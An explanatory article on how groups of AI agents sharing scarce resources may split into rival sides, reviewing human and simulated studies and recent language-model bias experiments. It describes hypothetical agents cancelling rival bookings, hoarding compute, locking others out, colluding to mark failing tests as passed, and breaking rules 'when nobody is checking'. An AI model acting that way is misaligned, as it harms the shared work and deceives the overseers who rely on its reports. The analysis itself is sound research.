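# Conflict between groups of AI agents with differing values over scarce resources

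## What group conflict between AI agents is

Group conflict between AI agents is a failure in which agents that share a limited resource split into sides, favour their own side, and work against each other instead of towards the common goal their owners intended. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes many steps towards a goal by itself. It may write code, run tests, send messages and book computing time without a person approving each step. Companies now run such agents in teams that share machines, budgets and deadlines.

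For example, a software company might have ten agents working on one product release, in two groups of five. Each group has 100 agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent working for one hour). The groups share 100 GPU-hours, which is time on the specialised chips that run their tests. Each wants 70 GPU-hours. The company has told one group to prioritise reliability and the other to prioritise speed.

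GPU-hours are a scarce resource in this company because the agents together want more hours than exist, and an hour that one agent uses is gone for the rest. The two requests total 140 hours, so the groups will be 40 hours short between them. The release is the shared goal, the result that both groups and the company want. Reliability and speed are local values, meaning aims or standards that one group pursues and the others affected do not share. Neither is a bad aim, and the company presumably cares about both, but it gave them to different agents.

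To an agent in the reliability group, its own group of five is the in-group and the speed group is an out-group. In-group favouritism means giving more help, trust or resources to in-group members than to comparable outsiders. A reliability agent shows favouritism if it gives a spare GPU-hour to a team-mate every time the two groups' tests are equally urgent. Giving the hour to a team-mate whose test is more urgent is good scheduling.

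Suppose the company's scheduler gives GPU-hours to whichever group argues harder for them. The groups are then in a contest, a rivalry in which each side's share depends on its effort against the other. Escalation occurs when each side answers the other's move with a more harmful one. For example, the speed group books hours it does not yet need, the reliability group cancels the bookings, and the speed group locks the reliability group out of the test machines. Words like "favour" and "hostile" describe what the programs do and do not imply that they feel anything.

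### Five links, five claims

The worry about the ten agents is really a chain of five suspicions:

1. GPU-hours run short.
2. The agents begin to act as two sides.
3. Agents on each side favour their own.
4. The sides attack each other's work and defend against attack.
5. The release loses work that it would otherwise have had.

Each link is a separate claim that can be false even if the earlier ones are true. The groups could respond to a shortage by splitting the pool 50–50. They could favour their own members for months without ever cancelling anyone's booking. The links can also occur in a different order. For example, a company that assigns its agents to named teams has divided them before anything runs short. A late release is poor evidence of conflict, since ten friendly agents queueing for too few machines would also lose time. Most experiments test one or two links. If agents in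 an experiment share more with their own team, that is evidence of favouritism, but it doesn't show whether they would sabotage anyone.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, that shared the goal of letting an ambulance through. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without this training.

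Conflict, broadly defined, is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives overlap but are not identical. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Suppose the two software groups each spend 20 agent-hours lobbying the scheduler and cancelling bookings, and the GPU-hours end up split 50–50 anyway. This counts as conflict because both groups would have been better off agreeing to that split at the start and keeping the 40 agent-hours for the release.

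Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. In the software company, the groups might collude by quietly agreeing to mark each other's failing tests as passed.

The running example is a case of conflict rather than miscoordination. Both groups are working on the same release, but agents have a common objective in the strict sense only if they rank all outcomes in the same way. The reliability group would take a sound release in May over a buggy one in April, and the speed group would not. The distinction matters in practice because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while conflict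 and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable.

They use "conflict" more broadly than people usually do, as they acknowledge. Their sense includes fishermen who empty a lake without quarreling. Group conflict is narrower because it requires sides, and effort that one side directs against the other.

### Robbers Cave

For the middle links of the chain, researchers on AI agents borrow heavily from experiments on people. The most famous took place in the summer of 1954 at a boys' camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports that the experimenters picked healthy, well-adjusted boys of about eleven who came from similar middle-class families in one city and didn't know each other. They chose the boys this way to rule out old grudges, poverty or troubled personalities as the cause of whatever followed.

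In the first stage, the researchers, who posed as camp staff, kept two groups of boys apart and gave each group tasks that its members had to do together. The groups developed their own leaders, norms and flags, and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two Eagles left because they were homesick, leaving eleven Rattlers and nine Eagles.

The second stage was a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and similar events. The winning group would get a trophy, medals and a pocket knife for each member, and the losers would get nothing. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the Rattlers seized and burned the Eagles' flag, the Eagles tore up a second Rattler flag, and staff had to stop the fist fights. Raids on cabins followed. During the first baseball game, an injured Rattler who was sitting out began shouting insults at the Eagles before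 he had spoken to any of them, so his hostility is hard to explain as a personal grievance.

For the third stage Sherif and colleagues first tried plain contact. They brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films and fireworks, and the boys used the occasions to jeer and to throw mashed potatoes. Then the staff introduced what Sherif called superordinate goals. Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, defined these as goals that strongly appeal to both groups and that neither can reach with its own resources. The staff cut off the camp's drinking water, so that both groups had to search for the fault. They offered a film that neither group could pay for alone, and they staged the breakdown of the truck that was to fetch the food. One such task did little. The boys worked together on the water supply and were hostile again at their next meal, as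 Bazar, in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, recounts. The effect built up over the series, and Sherif and colleagues measured it by asking the boys about friends, dislikes and the other group's character:

| Share of each group's answers | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, after joint tasks | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, after joint tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
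| Most-disliked boys chosen from the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

These shifts are large, but they come from twenty boys and only one pair of groups. *Promoting prosocial behavior in an unequal world* (2023) reports that later research has supported the use of goals that require both groups, and it names a large gap in resources between the groups as one obstacle to adopting such goals. A shared goal does not necessarily require both groups. If either of the two software groups could ship a version of the release alone, the release would not give them a reason to need each other, even though both want it.

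The main criticism of Robbers Cave is that the adults caused the conflict. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) draws on archives and interviews with former campers and staff. Perry adopts the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the camp held three groups, the third being the experimenters, who had the power. Staff ignored bullying and food fights that any ordinary camp would have stopped, and the boys noticed. Perry writes that staff supplied the matches for the flag burning, while Sherif and colleagues write that one of the boys found them. Sherif and colleagues openly describe some of the manipulation. They adjusted points to keep the scores close, and arranged for the Eagles to win the final treasure hunt because they feared that a defeat would break up the smaller group.

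Sherif's 1953 camp, a year before Robbers Cave, is more damaging. The boys made friends before the staff divided them, and competition produced sportsmanship and mutual help where Sherif had expected hostility. Perry reports that staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) places sabotage of this kind at Robbers Cave, but Perry's 2014 article and Platow and Hunter's *Necessarily collectivistic* (2014) both place it at the 1953 camp. Platow and Hunter defend Sherif and take the failed camp to show that competition stays friendly when a common "us" comes first. That reading is attractive but shaky, because the boys at Sherif's first camp, in 1949, also made friends before the split, and Bazar records that conflict formed there as planned. The 1953 boys had also worked out that they were in an experiment.

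Perry's evidence is also limited. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) concedes that the men's memories were often hazy after sixty years and that she does not claim that her sample is representative. I think the record as a whole supports only modest conclusions.

Two groups of strangers turned against each other when they competed for prizes that only one side could win. The adults supervising them tolerated aggression and sometimes aided it, so it is unknown whether competition alone would have caused the conflict. The same doubt applies to experiments on AI agents, because the researcher writes every instruction that the agents receive.

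### Groups without a prize to fight over

Sherif's boys had a reason to compete, but the social psychologist Henri Tajfel studied what happens when people have none. *Educating to Tolerance* describes his minimal group experiments, in which he assigned people to two groups at random but let them believe the assignment depended on their result in a small task. Each person then divided resources between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They usually followed a strategy of "maximum difference", choosing the widest gap in favour of their own side, whatever the totals. In the software company, a group using this strategy would rather get 50 GPU-hours while the other group gets 20 and 30 sit idle than get 55 while the other group gets 45.

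Lönnqvist objects that participants in this design could not use normal considerations such as merit, need or past dealings, and that they probably guessed what the experimenter was looking for. The result therefore shows that merely dividing people into groups can be enough to produce favouritism, but it is much weaker evidence of how strong favouritism is when people know more. Researchers have since run versions of the experiment on language models.

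Favouring one's own group is also different from harming the other group. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (2019) separates the two by including people who belonged to no group. When experimenters merely labelled participants A or B, 72% of the As and 80% of the Bs treated the other group exactly as they treated people with no group. They gave extra only to their own group. Participants did discriminate against the other group where the groups had a real rivalry.

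Hostility to outsiders does not always come with loyalty within the group, although the two rose together at Robbers Cave. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) repeated the experiment with scouts who already knew each other well, and solidarity within the groups fell during the camp. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, measured donations to schools and the return of lost letters among Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Conflict was associated with less help for the other side, but they found no evidence that it changed cooperation within each side. Favouritism and attack, the third and fourth links of the chain, therefore need separate evidence in people, and there is no reason to assume that they need less in AI agents.

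Integrated threat theory, which *Beyond the façade of generosity* summarises, holds that realistic threats, symbolic threats, negative stereotypes and anxiety about meeting outsiders can all worsen relations between groups. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety or resources, and a symbolic threat is a perceived danger to its values or traditions. To the reliability group, losing 20 GPU-hours is a realistic threat, and a proposal to drop its final round of checks is a symbolic one. The company could remove the shortage by buying 40 more GPU-hours, but the groups would still disagree about the checks.

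Researchers offer four explanations of why groups of AI agents might come into conflict. The first is scarcity. When groups compete for something only one of them can have, their members become loyal to each other and hostile to outsiders. The second is imitation, in which agents copy the favouritism they have seen others practise and use group names to decide whom to help. The third is that agents with incompatible instructions may undo each other's work and mistake the damage for an attack, even if none was hostile to begin with. The fourth is a failure of bargaining, in which both groups would gain from a deal but cannot agree on its terms or trust each other to keep it.

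## The case that competition for resources creates loyal and hostile groups

The argument for scarcity as the cause is that once all the software company's GPU-hours are in use, one group's gain is the other's loss. An agent can then improve its group's position by helping a team-mate use an hour well or by stopping a rival from using one. Since both help the group, agents that learn from results will come to do both, without anyone programming loyalty or hostility into them. The same should happen if the agents don't learn, but their owners copy the successful ones and discard the rest. Sherif explained Robbers Cave, where groups of boys competed for pocket knives, in much the same way.

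### Learning to disable a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks by trial and error to play a simple video game called Gathering. This was years before companies built agents on language models. In the game, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent gains from it only by having the apples to itself while the rival is away.

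The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept an agent out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for longer. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful and hits cost little time, against aggressive agents trained in the opposite conditions. These matches gave four average scores. R is the score of each of two peaceful agents, and P is the score of each of two aggressive ones. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressor scores T and the victim scores S. The game is a social dilemma if:

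- R > P and R > S, so mutual peace is better than mutual aggression and better than being the victim
- 2R > T + S, so mutual peace is better than an even chance of being the aggressor or the victim
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Most of the dilemmas in Gathering involved both greed and fear, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and take everything. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some. An agent therefore does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked. If the two software groups were in this position, each would gain by cancelling the other's bookings whether or not the other did the same.

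Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two agents hunted prey and earned more by catching it together. The Gathering result therefore does not show that more capable agents are generally more hostile. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, this was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it was hunting together rather than alone.

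Gathering is good evidence that scarcity can produce attacks, but it provides no evidence about loyalty because the agents had no team-mates to help.

Language models can also solve the game without fighting. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs that controlled ten agents on a large Gathering map, then revise the programs over three rounds. When the models were given only the average score between rounds, they wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted moves. When they were also given measures such as equality and peace, they wrote programs that assigned each agent the apples nearest to it and used no attacks. These programs collected only slightly more apples per step (3.53 against 3.47 for Claude, and 4.59 against 4.58 for Gemini). All ten agents ran the same program and the models had to maximise the agents' average score, so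 there was no opposing side to beat. Two models writing programs for rival teams might not choose to divide the apples peacefully.

### Selection for helping one's own kind

Favouritism towards one's own group can spread even among agents that never learn, if it helps them leave more copies of themselves. Ross Hammond (not the Hammond of *Multi-Agent Risks*) and Robert Axelrod modelled this in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Each agent lives on a grid and has one of four colours, a fixed rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and another for neighbours of other colours. Humanitarian agents help everyone, selfish agents help nobody, ethnocentric agents help only their own colour, and traitorous agents help only other colours.

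Each round has four steps:

1. A newcomer with a random colour and random rules arrives on an empty square.
2. Every agent helps or refuses each of its neighbours. Helping lowers the giver's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the receiver's by three.
3. Agents reproduce, starting from a 12% chance, if there is an empty square beside them. The offspring takes that square and copies its parent's colour and rules, apart from rare mutations.
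4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

About three-quarters of the agents end up ethnocentric. Offspring land next to their parents, so the grid fills with patches of relatives that share a colour and a strategy. Selfish patches grow slowly because their members don't help each other. Ethnocentric and humanitarian patches both grow well until they meet. At the border between two colours, a humanitarian agent loses one point by helping its ethnocentric neighbour, which gains three points and gives no help in return. The ethnocentric agents therefore reproduce faster and take the squares that fall empty.

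The scarce resource here is space, and favouritism wins most clearly once space runs out. However, the agents cannot attack each other, so the worst they can do to an outsider is refuse to help.

Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to advance the understanding of ethnocentrism. In other simulations, cooperation evolves to even higher levels when the colours are removed, because it is sustained by offspring living next to their parents. Small changes to where offspring are placed also change how often ethnocentrism evolves. This matters for AI agents because a company can start a new copy on any machine and assign it to any team, so the copy need not be near its "parent".

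### Selection for altruism and war together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) adds fighting between groups. It defines altruism as helping members of one's group while making oneself worse off, and parochialism as hostility towards outsiders. Both traits seem bad for the individual, since an altruist gives things up for others, and a parochial person misses out on trade with other groups and may die in a fight. Choi and Bowles asked whether the two traits could survive together when neither could survive alone.

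Their simulated people are either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, since parochial people who aren't altruists will not risk their lives for the group. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set out the steps. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant and non-altruistic, and runs for 50,000 generations. In each generation:

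1. Groups meet in pairs. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. Any other meeting is hostile.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group.
3. A hostile meeting turns into a war with probability D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with more of them wins with probability ½ + ½D, and otherwise the war is a draw.
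4. Each parochial altruist in a war dies with probability 0.14. If one group loses, each of its remaining members dies with probability 2.5 × D. Children of the winners fill the empty places.
5. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share.
6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. Some children mutate, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere.

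Suppose one group is 50% tolerant and 40% parochial altruist, and its neighbour is 80% tolerant and 10% parochial altruist. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. D is 0.3, so the chance of war is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The first group would have a 65% chance of winning that war, and three-quarters of the losers who survived the fighting would then die.

An altruist gets back less than 0.001 of each 0.01 contributed, so altruists become a smaller share of every group. They survive because groups with many parochial altruists tend to beat groups with few and replace the losers with their own children. The simulated population spends most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, parochial altruists are 4% of the population and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, they are two-thirds of the population, three-quarters of meetings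 are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of people each generation. The population can move from peace to war in under 200 generations.

The model supports the claim that loyalty and hostility can spread together, which Gathering could not test. It gives weaker support to the claim that scarcity triggers them. Choi and Bowles cite evidence that natural disasters and periodic shortages were associated with war among foragers, but their simulation does not model food shortages. The winners gain places to live, and the number of places is fixed. Choi and Bowles also say they have not shown that people have a genetic disposition to war, only that one could have evolved this way.

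The result also depends on differences between groups. Choi and Bowles found that larger groups and more migration, which both make groups more alike, reduce war and parochial altruism. If all ten agents are copies of one model and differ only in their instructions, the two software groups might be as alike as groups can be.

### Whether AI agents evolve this way

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection because AI systems vary, new ones retain features of old ones, and some spread more than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the argument more briefly and gives chimpanzees that attack other communities as an example of behaviour that selection can favour.

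Hendrycks describes a future in which companies give agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might weaken the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and will tend to outperform agents that obey the stricter limit, so other companies adopt the weaker one too. The same reasoning applies to the GPU-hours, because an agent that will cancel another group's bookings when nobody is checking has an option that a more scrupulous agent lacks.

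Hendrycks is mainly worried about AIs that are selfish towards humans, so applying his argument to conflict among AIs extends it. The argument also predicts hostility more clearly than loyalty, because a selfish agent has no obvious reason to help its team-mates. One possible reason is kinship. In biology, selection can favour helping relatives because they carry the same genes, and two copies of one AI model are more alike than any siblings. But this would make all agents running on the same model allies, including those on opposing teams. Kinship would divide the reliability group from the speed group only if the two groups ran on different models.

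Critics of Hendrycks accept that natural selection can make creatures selfish but doubt that AI development is enough like it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), calls selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and agrees that it could work in computers. But *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to animal domestication. Breeders chose dogs for obedience, and AI companies likewise use some foresight in choosing which systems to copy. On this view, even fierce competition between companies could favour docile agents, because customers pay for them.

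Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that Boudry agrees uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They respond that society should take precautions before the science is certain. The abstract of their original paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists developments that move AI towards open-ended evolution, including evolutionary searches over prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control selection, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators cannot act on it without a way to measure when a system has moved from one to the other.

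The software company is a breeder. It decides which agents to keep, and agents do not produce offspring just by winning GPU-hours. Much of the mechanism in the Hammond–Axelrod and Choi–Bowles models therefore does not apply. Part of the problem remains, because breeders can select only for what they notice. If the company keeps the agent settings that complete the most tests, and hoarding GPU-hours helps an agent complete tests, the company will breed hoarders without meaning to.

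AI agents can also inherit learned behavior, which the two models leave out. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later agents inherit improvements that earlier agents learned. A speed agent that discovers the benefits of booking early and booking too much could leave a note for its successors. Every later agent in the group could then start with the habit after one release rather than 200 generations.

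### Rivalry between teams of language models

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an outside rival makes agents more loyal. They drew on the theory of super-additive cooperation, which holds that people cooperate much more when repeated dealings are combined with competition between groups than when either occurs alone.

Their agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two agents that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 point each. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got nothing. Six agents played in each tournament, all running on the same small open model, and the prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid hinting at the right answer. In the first version of the tournament there were no teams, and each agent tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams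 of three competed for the highest team score and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents played both team-mates and rivals, and pursued both a high team score and a high personal score. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model and recorded how often the agents cooperated:

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Team-mates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
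| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, and most of their extra cooperation was between team-mates. Cogito did not fit the theory, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it was not playing strategically.

The results for Qwen3 and Phi4 have a simpler explanation than rivalry. A team gets 6 points when two team-mates both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with team-mates even if no other team exists. The researchers did not run a version with a team score and no opposing team, which they would have needed to show that rivalry matters.

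The averages for the third version also combine each agent's matches against two team-mates and three rivals. If matches were equally long, Phi4 could have treated rivals as it did in the second, rivals-only version, cooperated with team-mates 88% of the time, and still averaged 43%. Cooperation also rose in the opening round, when agents did not know whom they were facing. But an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a team-mate in the third version, compared with none in the second.

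The tournament is still evidence that some language models treat team-mates better than rivals when they have a team score to raise. A dashboard that ranks the software company's two groups might be enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Hunter-gatherers with four moralities

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society where they could starve. Agents lost health over time and recovered it by gathering plants or hunting. They could also talk, share food, have children, rob each other and fight. Hunting was dangerous and went better in groups.

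Each simulation began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone. Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents cared about their families, and selfish agents cared only about themselves. Children always inherited their parents' type. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, mostly under conditions that changed one feature of a baseline with plentiful food, and counted the runs in which each type still had living members at step 80:

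| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4.

Scarcity led to killing, though rarely, and the pattern of attacks was not what the competition view would suggest. Selfish agents attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never share and was therefore a direct competitor. Kin-focused agents also struck first at selfish agents. Of the agents in this society, they most resembled Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists, since they made sacrifices for their families and attacked outsiders. They survived in none of the runs with scarce food, while reciprocal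 agents did best in those runs. Reciprocal agents also had insiders and outsiders, but they chose allies by their conduct and mostly dealt with free-riders by excluding them.

With only four runs per condition, a difference between three survivals and two could easily be chance. The agents were also instructed to act as their moral types, and they did so closely enough that GPT-5 could identify an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time. The finding therefore shows which instructed types survive, not that hunger makes an agent selfish or loyal. The simulation also had only one small society and no rival tribes, so no type could benefit from being good at winning wars.

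### Whether loyalty is worth the fighting

Even if competition makes agents more helpful to their team-mates, a company that owns both teams benefits only if that help outweighs the damage the teams do to each other. Tonini and Galke's tournament cannot show whether it does. Agents could leave matches early and played different numbers of rounds, so the researchers did not compare total scores.

A rough calculation from Choi and Bowles's published numbers suggests that the average person in their simulation does better in peace than in war. The calculation assumes that every group is average, with altruists and parochials each making up 15% of the population in the peaceful condition and 85% in the warlike one. Each altruist adds a net 0.01 to the group, so cooperation within groups is worth more in war (0.0085 per person) than in peace (0.0015). But peaceful dealings between groups add another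 0.0136 per person in the peaceful condition and almost nothing in the warlike one. The average person therefore gets about 0.015 in peace and 0.0085 in war, and the warlike population must also replace the people it loses in fighting.

The warlike condition persists even though it leaves people poorer, because groups spread by beating their neighbours, not by being well off. The fact that evolution favoured rivalry in people therefore does not justify rivalry between AI teams. The software company has the same problem if it rewards whichever group finishes ahead. If one group loses 10 GPU-hours in a fight and its rival loses 20, the first group is more likely to win the reward, but the release has lost 30 GPU-hours.

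## The case that agents copy the favouritism they observe

An agent may favour its own group simply because it has seen the group's members favour each other. Suppose the software company adds an eleventh agent to the reliability group, and the newcomer has a GPU-hour to spare. It reads the team's log to see what the others did with theirs. If reliability agents always passed spare hours to each other, the newcomer will probably do the same, since language models are good at continuing patterns in text. If the log shows spare hours going to whichever group had the more urgent test, the newcomer will probably follow that pattern instead. GPU-hours are equally scarce in both cases, so the difference comes from the log. On this view, agents with an example to follow can take sides without competing for anything or having any sense of belonging.

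Most of the evidence comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small simulated societies. The experiments were designed to separate the influence of a group's name from that of its past behaviour, which earlier work had mixed together. For example, *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) found that favouritism built up over 500 turns when agents could see group labels, but its design could not show how much of the favouritism the labels alone caused.

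### Separating the label from the history

In Chen's basic design, eight agents form two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group. Each agent sees a log of what it gave, what it received and from whom, and which group everyone belongs to. By the end, the log has about thirty entries.

Each agent then makes a series of one-off decisions about how to divide ten points between two candidates. It has no memory of its other answers in the series, and the decisions come in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent can see the log. Favouritism is the number of points that go to the in-group candidate minus the number that go to the out-group candidate, so a split of 8–2 scores 6. Chen's two main measures are differences between conditions:

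- **Label effect** = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither
- **History effect** = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

Chen ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points and got nothing itself, as in Tajfel's experiments on people. In the other, it could keep as many points as it liked.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, behaved very differently in the two versions. When giving was free, its label effect was 6.23 points, roughly an 8–2 split between two agents it knew nothing about except their groups. Ten rounds of history added only 0.42. When giving was costly, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. Other models showed the same reversal, and a few showed almost no favouritism in either version:

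| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
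| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When giving left the giver with less, the history effect was about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It grew with the number of rounds. The effect peaked after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra, while GPT-4.1 and some other models were still becoming more partial after ten.

These figures are less stable than two decimal places imply, because each comes from only eight societies and the wording of the prompt strongly affects the weaker models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. The effect stayed above two points in nine stronger models under all four wordings Chen tried, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine.

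GPT-4.1 mini's history effect also varied with the size of the society, from 5.95 with four agents to 3.49 with eighteen. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports more generally that interaction between language models can magnify, create or overturn biases, and that these effects do not change linearly with the number of agents. Results from eight agents may therefore not predict how eight hundred would behave.

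### Why labels matter less when giving has a cost

To find out why the label had such a strong effect in the free version, Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time. In the original, more than half of the agents' splits were 10–0. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing cut that share to 25%. Adding the option to keep points cut it to zero, and the agent then kept about four points and divided the rest almost evenly. Chen argues that a free choice encourages the model to act out its group membership, since the label is the only difference between the candidates and the agent loses nothing by following it.

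Part of the drop comes from agents having fewer points to give away. An agent that keeps four of its ten points can favour one recipient over another by at most six. If GPT-4.1 mini had divided six points in the same proportions as it divided ten, its label effect would have fallen from 6.23 to about 3.7. It fell to 1.84, so the model also divided points more evenly, but smaller gifts could account for over half of the change.

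Larger gifts may also explain part of the history effect, because they leave room for larger gaps, and agents with a history kept far fewer points on nearly every model. But they cannot explain all of it. With the label alone, GPT-4.1 mini's gap was about 31% of the points it gave, assuming it kept four points. With a history added, the gap was at least 56%, even if the model gave everything away.

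Chen also argues that history had little effect in the free version because the label had already pushed favouritism close to its maximum. This fits GPT-5.6 Terra, whose label effect of 9.57 left less than half a point for history to add, but not GPT-4.1 mini, where history added hardly anything despite nearly four points of room.

### Earlier experiments with free choices

If Chen is right, much of the earlier evidence for group bias in language models overstates the effect of labels. Some of that evidence did not involve allocating resources. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and found that the models favoured in-groups and disparaged out-groups much as people do.

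Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, used games in which the model's choice could also affect its own payoff, and found that more capable models showed group effects more often. Chen therefore seems too sweeping in saying that every published minimal-group experiment on language models used choices that didn't affect the model's own payoff.

An experiment by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, fits Chen's description better. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, each playing a pupil at the same school. In each trial an agent chose one of thirteen ways to allocate points to two other pupils, and received nothing itself. Low-numbered options favoured the first pupil, high-numbered ones favoured the second, and option 7 treated them equally. When both pupils belonged to the same group, the agents' choices averaged close to 7.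 When the first pupil came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the choices shifted towards the first, averaging 4.17 in one version. Option 4 gave the first pupil 15 points and the second 9, while option 7 gave them 12 each.

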